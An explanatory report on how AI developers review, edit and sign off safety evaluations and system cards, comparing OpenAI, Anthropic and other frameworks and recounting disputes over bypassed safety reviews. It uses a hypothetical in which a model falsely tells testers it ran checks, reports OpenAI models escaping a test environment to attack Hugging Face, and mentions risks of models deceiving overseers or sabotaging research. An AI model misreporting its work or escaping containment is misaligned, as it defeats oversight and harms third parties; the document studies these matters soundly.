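# Internal executive review and sign-off of AI safety evaluations and model documentation

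## How a safety evaluation becomes a published document

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and publish part of what they find. Before publication, technical staff check the method, lawyers and security staff look for secrets, communications staff review the wording, and an executive approves both the document and the release of the model. Any of these reviewers can make the published account better or worse, and outsiders seldom learn what they did. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on leading models from 2023 to 2025 and found that only four stated whether they had gone through peer review or a quality check before publication. The study scored disclosure, so the other 16 reports may well have had unmentioned reviews.

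A safety evaluation is a test of what harmful things a model can do, or is inclined to do. Developers run these tests to inform decisions about developing or releasing a model. They report the results in a system card (some companies say model card), a public document on one model's evaluations, risks and safeguards. In a risk report, the developer uses evaluations and other evidence to argue how large the risk from its models is. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July 2026, has separate sections on the procedures for risk reports, their publication and redaction, and external review.

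That policy is a safety framework, a company's written rules that link levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards and name who decides. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks. In OpenAI's, for instance, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Companies therefore include evaluation results in a public document and also use them to help decide whether to deploy the model.

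### From model cards to public promises

The system card descends from the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) and presented at a conference in January 2019. They suggested that every released model come with a one- or two-page record of its intended uses, test results and known limits. Their sample card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, broke down error rates by age and gender, with 95% confidence intervals, and showed that the program too often classified older men as smiling. They did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training methods. They acknowledged that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)" and doubted that any standard format could soon prevent misleading cards, so they also wanted outside audits.

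Nearly all models now have cards, but their content varies widely. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can run. They found cards for 498 and safety-specific fields for 376. Many of the safety sections contained only general warnings that the model might produce harmful content, without describing how anyone had tested for it.

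Long system cards arrived with GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. Willison (2023), a software developer, noted that day that the technical report was 98 pages long. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* made up more than half of it. OpenAI had recruited over 50 outside experts to probe the model, and the card compares an early version, which had few safeguards, with the launch version. OpenAI told readers that the card was not comprehensive and that staff had cherry-picked the examples to illustrate particular harms. Its staff ran internal adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before release, although they had tested similar versions earlier.

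Publication was a matter of custom until July 2023, when several companies committed to it in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They agreed to publish a report for every significant new public release, covering the safety evaluations they had conducted, the model's significant limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The commitment applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, and companies could withhold evaluations of dangerous capabilities where disclosure would be irresponsible. The text contains no deadline for the report and no rule on who should check it.

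The second promise came on 21 May 2024, when the UK government announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to a set of safety commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, includes commitments to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to assign internal roles and responsibilities for carrying it out. The companies also promised public transparency, except where it would increase risk or give away commercially sensitive information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They would still share details too sensitive for the public with trusted parties such as their home governments. The exception is reasonable, but each company decides for itself, during internal review, whether it applies.

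Both promises were voluntary, but some of their content has since become law. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

### Accuracy, timeliness and candour

Whether a reviewer's change improves a document depends on what readers need from it, and they need three things that can come apart.

A document is accurate if its statements are true of the released model and are made with no more certainty than the evidence supports. It is timely if readers get it while they can still act on it, which for a customer choosing a model means by the day of release. It is candid if its authors plainly disclose what they know that readers would want to know, including bad results.

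A published safety document can fall short on accuracy, timeliness or candor. A developer might publish everything its staff believe about a model on launch day, including its failures, and still be wrong because an automatic grader had missed half the failures. A complete and correct account could also appear six weeks after launch. The hardest problem for an outsider to detect is a document that comes out on time and contains no false sentences but leaves out the result that matters.

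*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies reported only one of two kinds of evaluation. Pre-mitigation evaluations measure what a model can do before the developer adds safeguards, and post-mitigation evaluations measure whether the safeguards work. Google's card for Gemini 1.5 had only post-mitigation results. Anthropic reported results for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refused requests, but no post-mitigation results.

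The researchers' own small experiment shows how missing tests can mislead a reader. Two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, both answered 70–75% of a set of questions on hazardous chemistry correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A reader who saw only the knowledge scores would have thought the two equally risky. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the knowledge test as a stand-in, and they did not present the exercise as a formal safety evaluation. An omission like this is a failure of candour only if the company had run the missing tests, or knew that their absence mattered and kept quiet about it. A reader usually cannot tell from the card alone whether either is true.

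### From test to publication

A hypothetical finding can illustrate what happens at each stage. A developer gives its new model 100 programming tasks and asks it after each one to report what it did. In 7 of the 100 trials, the model misleads its testers by reporting a check it never ran.

The evaluation team first decides which version of the model to test, which tools and safeguards to include, which tasks to run, and how many times to run them. Later reviewers can do little to correct a poor choice. If the team tests a version from a month before launch and nobody repeats the test, the model card will describe a model that no customer can use.

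Graders next read the transcripts and decide what counts as misleading. A false report caused by confusion can look identical to one that covered up a skipped step, so the graders' rule may change the count by several trials, and readers need to know the rule. The team then drafts its finding, "In 7 of 100 trials the model told testers that it had run a check when it had not," and attaches the prompts.

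In technical review, colleagues check that the numbers match the logs, that the tested version is the one on its way to customers, and that the method supports the claim. Staufer and colleagues accept that a company's own experts can do this, provided they took no part in the evaluation. Here the reviewer objects that the draft gives a bare count. Seven in 100 is what happened in one batch of trials, and another batch might have produced four or eleven. With p for the observed rate (0.07), n for the number of trials (100) and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of underlying rates that fit the result:

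(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval is 3.4% to 13.7%, or roughly 3% to 14%. The reviewer adds it to the sentence so that readers can see how uncertain an estimate from 100 trials is. If the next model misleads its testers in 4 of 100 trials, the company won't have good grounds to announce progress. The interval accounts only for random variation, and it assumes that the trials were independent. If the team had instead run ten tasks ten times each, the correct interval would probably be wider. The interval also doesn't measure how often the model misleads people in ordinary use, where the tasks are different.

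A confidentiality reviewer looks for trade secrets, personal data and dangerous technical detail. This one removes the prompts, on the ground that anyone who had them could train a future model to pass the test. That is a fair reason, but outsiders can no longer repeat the trials or judge whether the prompts pushed the model into lying. How much the document suffers depends mostly on how the reviewer removes them. It loses little if the reviewer marks the redaction, describes the kind of prompts removed, and perhaps gives a government institute a full copy. If the reviewer leaves the removal unmarked, readers do not even know what to ask for, and the document is less candid than the draft.

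The communications reviewer checks whether outsiders will understand the text, whether it is consistent with the company's other statements, and how journalists are likely to read it. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) suggests that documentation is fragmented partly because safety teams assess risk while communications teams handle the message, but it does not test this explanation.

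In the example, the reviewer proposes adding that the testers designed the tasks to tempt the model into cutting corners. This improves the document, since readers might otherwise think that 7% of everyday conversations contain a lie. The reviewer also proposes milder wording, "In rare cases the model's summary of its work was incomplete." This badly weakens the document, partly because it removes the count. Although each word alone might pass as a matter of tone, "rare" is hard to defend when the true rate on these tasks could be as high as one in seven, and "incomplete" is false because the model reported something that did not happen.

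So far the reviewers have mostly made recommendations, which the decision-maker may reject. But the document or the release does not go ahead without sign-off. Companies differ in who can give it, and in some cases a board or an outside body also has oversight, meaning it can inspect the decision and sometimes reverse it.

The executive who signs decides whether the text is true and complete enough for the company to stand behind, and whether the risk left after safeguards is low enough to release the model. The second decision is called risk acceptance. Mitchell and colleagues treated the two as separate, since they intended a model card to accompany a model only after a careful review had found that the model's foreseeable benefits outweighed its foreseeable risks. The Seoul commitments also put the conditions for deploying a model and the promise of transparency in separate paragraphs.

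An executive can be right to approve the document and wrong to approve the release, or the reverse. If the executive restores the original sentence, including the interval, but lets the model update hospital medication records with nobody checking its work, the document is good and the release is reckless. If the executive keeps the milder wording but limits the model to drafting code in a product that shows users a log of every check that actually ran, the release is easy to defend but the text is still untrue. In the example, if the executive restores the sentence and accepts the risk because of the log, the rate is still 7 in 100. The authors can improve the document by adding the executive's reason, so that readers can judge it for themselves. Omitting the risk because it was accepted would weaken the document.

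At publication, someone has to confirm that the public file is the approved version and that it is dated. The documentation lag is the number of days between the model's release and the publication of its model card.

The document needs updating after approval, because models change and so does the evidence about them. Mitchell and colleagues argued for a new model card with every new version. They cited a program for detecting abusive comments whose first version handled sentences containing words such as "gay" poorly and whose fifth did much better. But Mamirov and colleagues, who reviewed documents from five leading developers and 100 cards on Hugging Face, write that major changes to a model rarely lead to a corresponding update, though they give no count. In the invented case, the team repeats its test after launch with 1,000 trials, and the model misleads the testers in 110. The new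 rate is 11%, with an interval of about 9% to 13%. The rate falls inside the range that the technical reviewer had added, so the original document accurately reported what was known at the time. The company should still publish the new figure, with its date and the old figure beside it, because customers who planned around 7% now have reason to revise their plans.

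## Who signs: the written approval procedures at AI companies

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee accepts the remaining risk and decides whether to release a model. An internal panel advises beforehand, and the board can reverse the decision. Other large developers also leave the decision to senior staff, though they differ in how clearly they identify the decision-maker and in what they tell their boards. These written procedures deal mainly with releasing models and contain much less about who approves the system card.

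### How OpenAI built its procedure

OpenAI first published an approval arrangement in a statement for the UK AI Safety Summit of November 2023, which described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with Microsoft. The board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain level of capability. It has no role in the decision rules that OpenAI published in April 2025.

The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, was a beta dated 18 December 2023. In it, OpenAI (2023) tied deployment and further development to a model's level of risk and set up a dedicated Preparedness team, whose duties included running safety drills and helping to arrange outside audits. OpenAI also created the Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from across the company, to prepare its leadership and board for safety decisions. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness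 Framework*, a critique of the beta, proposed adding outside members so that the group could scrutinise OpenAI more independently. OpenAI did not adopt this proposal in the next version, which defined the group as an internal body of OpenAI leaders.

OpenAI's board became involved later. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* reports that in May 2024 the company set up a Safety and Security Committee, led by three directors and Sam Altman, the chief executive, to make recommendations to the full board. Altman therefore helped lead a committee that advised on safety decisions at the company he ran. That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The three other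 members named did not include Altman.

Under the September announcement, company leaders would also brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. OpenAI said the committee had already reviewed the launch criteria and evaluation results for its o1 model, but did not report whether the committee had asked for any changes.

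### Version 2, from test result to decision

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, contains the fullest account of who does what. It covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area. A model at the High threshold makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical threshold could open up a new kind of threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development.

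The process begins with automated tests. Staff decide in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. They compile the results, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper work, such as tests by human experts or an outside evaluator. It weighs how sound the tests were as well as the scores.

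If the model has crossed a threshold, the group needs a second document, the Safeguards Report. In it, staff list the ways severe harm could occur, match each one to a safeguard, give evidence that the safeguard works, and estimate the remaining risk. They should also note important limits to the information. The group may then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions or stronger protections. OpenAI asks the group to keep such demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

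OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (February 2025) presented the group as a source of "structured oversight and decision making". Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, however, the group gives guidance and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions, as the company explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. "Leadership" here means the chief executive or a designated person, who accepts any remaining risk and decides whether to release the model.

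Suppose a new model reaches the High threshold in biology. The group finds that users can still use prompts to get around the model's refusals, and it recommends releasing the model only to vetted laboratories. Leadership wants to release it to everyone. Under the framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model without sufficient safeguards, so leadership would have to judge the safeguards sufficient, and the framework leaves that judgment to leadership. OpenAI would keep a record of the group's reasoning, and the board could overrule leadership.

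The group does make the final decision on some questions. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. It also decides whether the framework applies to a model in doubtful cases. This second power matters because a release outside the framework needs neither of the two reports.

The group also depends on the people it advises. Leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms, which it can renew. The chair makes any final decision the group needs. Leadership can also act without the group's participation, because, as OpenAI puts it, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". There is a fair reason for such a rule, since a panel that could block a release by failing to meet would have an unintended veto. But the rule is not limited to emergencies, for which OpenAI has a separate fast-track procedure, and OpenAI could have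 set the group a time limit instead.

Above leadership, the Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, while the board can reverse decisions. Version 2 does not require anyone to tell the committee when leadership has rejected the group's advice, nor does it require the committee to review a decision before the release. The briefings promised in September 2024 probably fill part of this gap, but a briefing on evaluation results could still omit that the group had recommended something else.

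Changes to the framework follow the same process. The group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. Leadership can therefore rewrite the framework that constrains its own decisions, though the board can intervene.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written mainly to meet new laws in California and the European Union, adds a requirement that OpenAI write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. The justification draws on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and, where available, input from outside experts. This requirement is useful because it gives later reviewers something definite to check. For instance, if OpenAI justifies a release by relying on a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions, evidence that users can easily get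 round the filter should reopen the decision.

The second document also covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas version 2 defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes to the document, and the company presents important changes to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. However, the document refers readers to version 2 for who approves a deployment. When OpenAI (2026) published the document on 28 May 2026, it described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

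### OpenAI's changes in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that a separate unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach that went beyond its current framework, which it would "evolve". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was already under way.

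OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its framework by mid-November, so its published rules on who decides were still those of version 2, from April 2025. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and it linked to the April 2025 announcement when it mentioned the framework. In November, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* still described the process in version 2's terms. This is a little awkward for OpenAI, which had written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. That was not a promise, though, and the company did describe new safeguards for Astra in its posts.

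The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team is about who does the work those rules govern. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI disputed the report on the record the next day, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report, and Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

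The two accounts are closer than the headlines suggest. In both, senior specialists lead the work on separate risks, but the accounts differ on whether those specialists still have a team around them. Constantin concluded that no single team now had the whole picture. If OpenAI's description is right, one executive still does, though an executive who receives three reports may notice less than a team that works on all three risks together. The change probably broke no written rule, because Version 2's decision rules assign duties to the advisory group, leadership and the board, and do not mention the Preparedness team.

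OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages in a model's life: research, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI also wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee.

The word "may" in the post is not good evidence that OpenAI has weakened the group's role. Read strictly, it would allow staff to approve a release without consulting the group, whereas version 2 has the group review every deployment that the framework covers. But the post also covers early research, where version 2 never required the group to review every step, so "may" could reflect the wider range of decisions. A blog post also does not obviously replace a formal framework. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing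 the new framework.

Neither the November post nor OpenAI's other recent statements make clear who conducts the new reviews. OpenAI's *AI policy window*, for example, says that Astra had to undergo an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, before wider use inside the company. This description leaves open who judged the result and whether anyone could overrule that judgement.

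### Anthropic and the other developers

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff reported on a model's capabilities and, where necessary, its safeguards to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee responsible for ensuring that the company designs and implements the policy well. These two made the final determination and decided whether to deploy the model.

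If they decided to go ahead, they first had to send their decision, the underlying report and the feedback from colleagues and outsiders to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. Neither body had to consent, but both received the critical comments automatically, whereas OpenAI's committee may have to know enough to ask for them. Changes to Anthropic's policy needed the board's approval, after consultation with the Trust, while at OpenAI leadership decides on changes to the Preparedness Framework.

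Anthropic has since rebuilt its policy around risk reports. The 2025 clauses show how it divided authority at that time, and different people may approve risk reports today.

The other developers' 2025 frameworks were less specific. In February, Google DeepMind wrote that "appropriate" governance bodies would review and approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold, meaning a test result that suggested the model might be close to a dangerous capability. It gave three internal councils as examples but did not commit to any of them. The same month, Meta left the decision to an unnamed leadership team, which could approve a model, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. At Microsoft, the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, would decide after receiving a recommendation. In August, xAI wrote that it intended to designate "risk owners" responsible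 for reducing particular risks, but people in such a role do not necessarily have the power to stop a release.

| Company and edition | Who reviews or recommends | Who decides | Who stands above the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group, which leadership appoints | Chief executive or designated person | Board committee can review, and the board can reverse |
| Anthropic, May 2025 (since rewritten) | Staff who write the reports, with internal and outside feedback | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision before deployment |
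| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Staff who run the tests and draft a response | "Appropriate" internal councils | No body named |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams, other specialists as needed | A leadership team | No body named |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff who assess the model and make a recommendation | Executives responsible for AI governance, or delegates | Internal audit and the board, through ordinary corporate oversight |
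| xAI, August 2025 | "Risk owners" for particular risks | No single decision-maker named | No body named |

The table compares what companies wrote, and a company's internal rules may be stricter or looser than its framework. But a vague framework makes it hard for outsiders to establish that a company broke its own procedure. If Google DeepMind's councils had disagreed about a release, for instance, the 2025 wording would not have settled whose view prevailed.

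### What the rules omit about the public document

OpenAI's version 2 is the most detailed of these procedures on the release decision, but its treatment of the published findings is thin. The two reports that go to the Safety Advisory Group are internal. OpenAI promises to release information about major deployments, including the scope of testing, the capability results in each area and the reasoning behind the decision to deploy. For models beyond the High threshold, it also promises information about safeguards. These promises are substantial, but no clause assigns anyone to turn the internal reports into the public account or limits who may edit that account before publication.

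This matters in a case like the hypothetical one, where a communications reviewer wanted to replace "7 of 100 trials" with "rare cases". Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group would have seen the original number in the Capabilities Report and could have given sound advice about the release. But the framework has no rule about editing, so another person could then have removed the number from the system card, leaving the public less informed than the people who made the release decision.

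Disagreement within the advisory group could similarly be left out of the record. OpenAI documents the group's decision and its reasoning, but does not commit to recording how many members disagreed or why. If five of nine members favoured a release and four thought the safeguards inadequate, the record could contain only a recommendation to deploy and the majority's reasons. The board committee would then have to ask whether anyone had objected. Anthropic's 2025 rule was better here because the internal feedback was sent with the report, though someone still had to collect the feedback and pass it on faithfully.

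Unusually, any OpenAI employee can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. The employee could then compare the recommendation with what the company did and what it told the public. OpenAI also promises to track and investigate concerns that employees raise about possible violations of the framework. This could protect an evaluator who thinks a system card misreports a result.

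However, it is likely to work too late. Under Version 2, evaluators have no right to see the final text before publication, so they may first read the altered sentence when the public does. They would then be asking the company to correct a public document during a launch, which is much harder than asking a colleague to restore a number in a draft. A company could easily give its evaluators a day to check the final text, and some may already do so informally.

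Version 2 also sets no deadline for publication. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is clearer about timing. It states that OpenAI publishes details of its assessments in system cards or other reports "when a model launches", though this leaves room for argument over what counts as a launch and how much detail has to be ready. Under the same framework, OpenAI must publish its reasons for an important change to the document within 30 days. It also decides at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. Since OpenAI is willing to commit to these time limits, it could also set one for system cards.

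### The case for senior sign-off

The companies say little about why senior executives should sign off, but their rules suggest four reasons. A senior executive can answer for the decision, can see all the risks at once, has the authority to stop a launch, and can keep dangerous details from being published. Each reason has some merit, but they support an executive's control over releases much better than control over findings.

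Accountability is the most familiar reason for having one person sign. When a large group shares a decision, each member can plausibly blame the others, but a chief executive who has accepted a risk in writing cannot easily do that. Under version 2, the person who makes the final decision also has to provide the resources for safeguards. If that person accepts a risk because a better safeguard would take too long, others can fairly ask why the company did not pay for it sooner.

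People can hold an executive to account only if they know what the executive decided and what advice the executive received. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for a deployment, but not to name the person who made the decision or to disclose a Safety Advisory Group recommendation against it. The board can find out and employees can request a summary, but customers and the public can do neither. If a designated deputy makes the decision, outsiders may not even know whom to question. Senior sign-off lets the board hold someone responsible. The company would have to publish the name and the recommendation for the public to do the same.

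One argument for executive sign-off is that specialists each see only part of the risk. A biologist may know that a model's advice on growing a pathogen is accurate without knowing how well the company can detect a user who asks for it. Somebody has to combine these judgements, and that person should also know about security, the planned product and what rival models can already do. The argument seems stronger after OpenAI's reorganisation, because a company that assigns each risk to a different specialist has a greater need for someone who looks at all of them.

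Even so, the person may not have to be the chief executive. The Safety Advisory Group draws its members from across the company for this purpose. Leadership mainly adds knowledge of the business, including the cost of delay, and that knowledge can distort a judgement about risk as easily as improve it. The executive also depends on summaries, and someone who has time to read only the first page of a Capabilities Report will probably miss an error or omission in it.

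Under Version 2, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, on the theory that OpenAI's restraint would then prevent less harm. Senior people are well placed to make this decision because it requires a view of the whole industry, but a company losing customers to that rival would be tempted to get it wrong. Version 2 therefore sensibly requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change will not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

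Perhaps the strongest argument for executive sign-off is that executives have the authority to stop a launch. If a serious problem emerges two days before a release, a chief executive can cancel contracts, reassign engineers or disappoint investors, which an evaluator usually cannot do. OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 offers some evidence. After the Hugging Face attack and the warning about Astra, the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also held back its largest planned training run. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought great cost and delays to its research. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

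The episode shows that OpenAI could stop expensive work, but it is limited evidence that sign-off works. The pause covered training, not a launch, and smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI did not disclose who first proposed the pause or whether the Safety Advisory Group had recommended it. The attack on Hugging Face had already happened, which must have made the pause much easier to justify. It would be stronger evidence if an executive cancelled a launch because of an evaluation alone, without an incident.

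A more basic objection is that whoever can stop a launch can also let it proceed, and the argument only requires the executive to have the power to stop it. A company could let several people stop a release but require the chief executive's approval to go ahead. OpenAI already does something like this for its research. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, and they do not need senior sign-off to do so.

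Version 2 has no such rule for launches. An unconvinced Safety Advisory Group can ask for more evidence, but leadership may proceed without it. Cost might justify the difference, since pausing one training task for an afternoon costs little and postponing a product can be very expensive. There could also be a case for a stricter rule at launch, because a company can resume a postponed launch but cannot undo harm that a released model has already done. A power to delay a launch for, say, a week, during which the board must hear the objection, would give the advisers some influence while leaving the final decision with the executive.

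Some evaluation results could help a person build a weapon or break into a computer system, and authors who have spent months on a test may underestimate how much their work reveals. They may also not know what other sensitive material the company has published that a reader could combine with theirs. It would be reckless to let every evaluator publish whatever they liked, so a final check by someone with access to everything is reasonable.

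The check calls for expertise more than seniority, however. A biosecurity specialist can judge a laboratory protocol better than a chief executive can. Version 2 also lets OpenAI redact or summarise its disclosures "where necessary", for example to protect intellectual property or safety. Removing a recipe for a pathogen on safety grounds protects the public. But OpenAI could also remove an embarrassing failure rate on the ground that it reveals something about its training methods, which would mostly protect the company. OpenAI does not promise to mark its cuts or explain them, so a reader cannot tell which kind of cut it has made. It could do both while keeping the executive's final check and losing very little secrecy.

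## When release decisions bypass, overrule or follow the safety review

Staff may skip a company's written safety review procedure, or conclude that the relevant rule does not cover the model. If the review goes ahead, executives may follow its advice or reject a warning that comes out of it. Unless they cancel the launch, customers see only a new model on sale, whichever of these happened. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions therefore comes from court testimony, leaks and the companies' own announcements.

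### The India test and GPT-4 Turbo

The best-known claims of a skipped review concern the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam Online's summary, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in 2022 on Bing users in India without their knowledge. OpenAI had reportedly advised against this, and Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance. Tasha McCauley, then a director of OpenAI, heard about the test informally after a directors' meeting.

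It is unclear who at OpenAI knew about the test. According to the same account, nobody told OpenAI's leadership about it at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it. Perhaps someone below the leadership gave the advice, or the leadership knew of the proposal but not that Microsoft had acted on it. Sam Altman deserves less blame for not telling the directors about the test if he did not know about it himself.

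The test came up again in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the company's charitable mission. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified about test versions launched in India through the partnership with Microsoft. According to Courthouse News, she considered the decision to launch "without initial safety or board approval" a sign that OpenAI was not upholding its safety processes. She faulted OpenAI for a launch that The New Yorker's sources attributed mainly to Microsoft. The word "initial" does not rule out a later approval.

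The accounts of the test fit two explanations for why Microsoft went ahead. Its staff may have believed that a limited test did not count as a deployment, which would mean the two companies had written an unclear rule. Or they may have known that they needed clearance and proceeded anyway, in which case the rule was clear but OpenAI had no practical way to enforce it against its partner.

Altman allegedly tried to avoid the review for GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, gave sworn video testimony that jurors watched in the same trial. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the board. When asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". AI Directory, a minor website, adds that she had checked with Jason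 Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, found that his account did not match Altman's, and made sure the model went through the board anyway. If that is right, the review took place, and the remaining dispute is whether Altman misreported legal advice to avoid it.

Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, had made the same accusation in a 52-page memo to OpenAI's independent directors in 2023, in a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". The memo adds little corroboration. In his deposition of 1 October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), Sutskever said that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about the matter. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, he did not know. He also realised in hindsight that he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed the review. He said he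 had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

The allegation therefore rests mainly on Murati's account. She testified under oath, had spoken to both men, and was not simply trying to get rid of Altman. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification when they removed him. Even so, Altman could have misunderstood a conversation with Kwon. It was also reasonable to argue that a new version of a model the board had already approved did not need a second approval. A short written opinion from Kwon at the time would have settled what the legal advice was without Murati having to compare the two men's recollections.

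Other complaints from the same period concern OpenAI's board of directors, which is separate from the joint safety board. Helen Toner, a director who voted to remove Altman in November 2023, explained her reasons in a May 2024 podcast interview, saying that the directors learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*; Silicon UK). Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified in 2026 that the directors had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication before that launch. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but on this point she agrees with Toner, who has no such tie. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner also testified to a pattern of behaviour that included resistance to the directors' oversight.

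These statements are good evidence that the directors could not oversee the launch of ChatGPT. They are much weaker evidence that OpenAI skipped a safety review, because staff could have tested the product thoroughly without telling the directors.

The trial did not settle whether what Murati and Campbell said about the safety board was true, because jurors had to decide about OpenAI's change from its original nonprofit form. The judge told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). The jury rejected Musk's claims later that month, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026).

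### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed clause

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released it without safeguards the framework required. These safeguards were meant to protect against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its overseers or sabotaging research. Nolan (2026) reported the claim and OpenAI's denial in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

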